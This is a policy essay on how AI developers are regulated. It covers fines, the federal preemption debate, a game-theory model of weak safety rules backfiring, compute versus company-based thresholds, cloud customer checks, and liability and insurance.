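The maximum European fine also lags behind fast growth, because it is based on revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's maximum in 2026 is 3 percent of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. Its maximum in 2027 will be at least $1 billion, based on revenue for the first nine months of 2026. That is still much less than the gross profit Anthropic could lose each year after a lasting one-month setback. However, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost far more than the fine.

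The state fines are tiny for a leading lab. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. So these laws must rely mostly on publicity, honest reporting and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the authorities. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. They may have supported it because they wanted common rules, because the rules would be only a small burden on them, or both.

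### What Congress might change

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a debate about whether Congress should override state laws. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

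According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties support requiring frontier developers to adopt a plan for managing risks, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reach roughly the same companies as the state laws. The bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from giving developers new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not yet released the full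 text.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a lab with $200 million in sales, but less than a hundredth of a percent for one with more than $20 billion. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

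The original version of the bill would have left states free to regulate deployers, the businesses that put AI to use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress had then placed few requirements on developers, application firms could have faced the strictest rules.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

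*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when regulators put safety rules on one layer but not another. In this setup, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. First the regulator announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

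In a simple version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer contributes *d*, the specialist adds *s*, and the developer keeps a share *δ* of the revenue, their payoffs are:

- Developer: *δ*(*d* + *s*) – *d*²
- Specialist: (1 – *δ*)(*d* + *s*) – *s*²

With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or about 0.19.

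Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 and holds only the specialist responsible. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist would still add all 0.4 itself, because it would then earn 0.04 instead of the nothing it would get by walking away. The developer gets half the revenue, 0.2, without spending anything on safety. This is slightly more than its original payoff, so it stops investing in safety, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

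The table applies Laufer and colleagues' equations to several rules, with the revenue split fixed at half each.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
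| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on the specialist alone improves safety but shifts the specialist's profit to the developer. With suitable rules on both, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company benefits when the other invests more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless rules make it binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

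In the paper's example, the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The companies can renegotiate their revenue shares after they learn of the rule, and they choose the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. The developer takes 88 percent of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

That is a small decline, but the drop can be larger when the developer has a fixed, large share of the revenue:

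| Developer's share of revenue | Rules on the specialist that reduce safety | Largest possible fall in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Between 0.45 and 0.50 | 10% |
| 50% | Between 0.375 and 0.50 | 25% |
| 80% | Between about 0.30 and 0.50 | About 39% |

A rule below these ranges changes nothing, because the developer does better by investing as before. A rule above 0.5 can't lower safety, because the safety level without regulation is 0.5. Weak rules on application firms therefore become riskier as labs take a larger share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis argues that labs' share has been growing since late 2025.

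Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the simple version of their model, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both companies share in the revenue. They also solved 49,686 cases of a version in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect. Both results are mathematical, and no one has yet tested them on real AI companies.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in safety without regulation, and no rule could make matters worse. The warning therefore applies much better to failures that buyers notice, such as deleted files, than to failures such as a model helping a stranger make a pathogen.

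The developer can leave safety work, such as removing a dangerous ability, to the specialist only if the specialist can do it at a reasonable cost. Otherwise the specialist would drop out and both would earn nothing. The developer must also expect the specialist to obey the rule, so it can't rely on a specialist that could ignore the rule without penalty.

The model also has only one developer. If an application firm could switch to a rival lab's safer AI model, its supplier might not cut back on safety, so competition between labs could weaken the effect.

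### Rules for models or for whole companies

Compute thresholds have practical advantages. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that training compute is fairly easy to measure and closely related to what a model of a given type can do. Thresholds also exempt most small developers automatically, because the largest training runs are so expensive.

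The exemption will shrink as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. But some dangerous models might stay below that threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators have been able to track companies and predict their progress because better models came mainly from larger runs of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The size of a pretraining run is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if progress comes from other sources. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

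Thresholds would therefore lose much of their reach if profits moved to fast followers, which build capable models cheaply by copying the leaders. The laws partly address this, since the Illinois threshold also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Center for Data Innovation adds that the European Commission can amend its threshold to account for better chips and algorithms, while California requires only an annual reassessment. The group wants Congress to have a federal testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), develop and update a definition based on dangerous abilities. Such a definition would track the risk more closely, but developers might have to train and test a model before they knew whether the law covered it.

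*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Regulators could select these companies by how much they spend on AI research and development. That test would cover the hypothetical lab with few sales, because most of its $3 billion annual loss comes from research. Company-wide rules can also cover a lab's security, as well as the experiments and unreleased models that account for much of its research spending.

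Illinois has gone partway towards this by adding a revenue test and duties on internal use. But the result of a revenue test can depend on how companies write their contracts. If customers pay $600 million for a lab's model and the lab records all of it as revenue, the lab counts as large. If the lab instead sells wholesale to a distributor that keeps 30 percent, it may record only $420 million and escape the heavier duties. A lab that sells more through distributors could therefore move out of a regulator's reach even if its model stays the same.

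A spending test avoids that problem, but it would miss a small team that found a cheap way to build a very capable model. Regulators could keep a compute or capability test as a backup. They could also update the spending threshold, although they might not learn about the team until it released something.

Another company-based proposal would create a self-regulatory organisation, a body that is run partly by the industry and whose rules have the force of law. The American model is FINRA, which oversees securities firms under a framework set by Congress, according to the Cato Institute. Lawfare reported that all frontier developers would have to follow the AI body's rules but could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. It also reported that the executive branch was considering the idea.

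Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. In response, Lawfare proposes designing the body's governance carefully and giving the supervising agency real power over it. The risk of capture would probably grow if one or two labs earned most of the profits and paid most of the membership fees, because the body would then depend on the companies it was supposed to discipline.

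### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Cloud companies can see who is renting large numbers of chips and can cut off a suspicious customer, though they can't make a model safe. Gertz and Kilcrease propose "know your customer" rules for data centres, like the checks banks make before opening an account, along with security standards and audits of how customers use the machines. The United States could require foreign buyers of its AI infrastructure to accept these conditions, then apply similar ones at home so that nobody gains by moving abroad.

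This works while a few American companies supply most of the world's best chips and data centres. It would work less well if profits and customers moved to suppliers outside American control, such as Huawei, if better algorithms let people train capable models on far fewer chips, or if criminals could run good open-weight models on small clusters. Gertz and Kilcrease accept these limits but argue that large-scale misuse would still take a lot of computing, which would be hard to get outside approved channels. For smaller attacks, they would add better defences, especially against cyberattacks and biological threats.

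Chip sellers also have to be willing to check their buyers. Lau and colleagues reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the checks on a large and valuable buyer failed. Members of both parties were pushing for tighter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

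A cloud company may also hesitate to report a lab that it profits from. Amazon, for example, is a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Google and SpaceX each own data centres and a frontier lab, so they would be reporting on their own training runs. A rule that relies on cloud companies' reports would need outside auditors in these cases, and the more labs and data centres share an owner, the less independent information regulators would get from cloud companies.

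### Liability, insurance and government contracts

Regulators can also reach AI through its uses, by making someone pay when it causes harm. Gertz and Kilcrease note that courts have little guidance on dividing responsibility among the developer, the application firm and the user. They want lawmakers to settle this in advance and to avoid a broad exemption like the one that protects social media companies from liability for their users' posts. Until then, regulators and industry could agree on good safety practice, which courts could use to decide whether a company was negligent.

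Liability works poorly against a company that has much less money than the harm it could cause. Suppose an application has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm. But if the application firm has only $50 million, bankruptcy limits its losses to that amount, so the precaution saves it $250,000 on average and it will probably take the risk. A distribution owner with $90 billion in yearly profit would buy the precaution if a court could hold it responsible.

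If labs and distributors take more of the profits, liability will deter application firms less. Lawmakers could make labs and distributors share the liability, but a lab might then refuse customers in risky fields such as medicine, including some that would use its model well.

They could also require insurance. If premiums matched the expected harm, the $2 million precaution would cut the firm's premium from $10 million to $5 million, giving it a good reason to take the precaution. Insurers would first need a way to tell which products are safer, so Gertz and Kilcrease suggest independent bodies that certify models and applications. They also want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to explain when companies must tell investors about AI risks.

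Governments can set safety standards in their own contracts, and businesses might copy those standards. A government has less influence over a lab that earns most of its money elsewhere and can afford to lose the contract. Government contracts can also work against safety when the agency buying the model wants fewer safeguards, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

All three approaches rely on companies responding to market incentives. Anton Leicht supports that idea in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* but sees limits to it for AI that companies develop outside an ordinary market. Certificates and purchasing terms would have little effect on a lab that used its best model only internally. Gertz and Kilcrease would require companies to tell CAISI about certain severe risks even in models they never sell. Illinois will collect similar information when labs start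 sending it confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.
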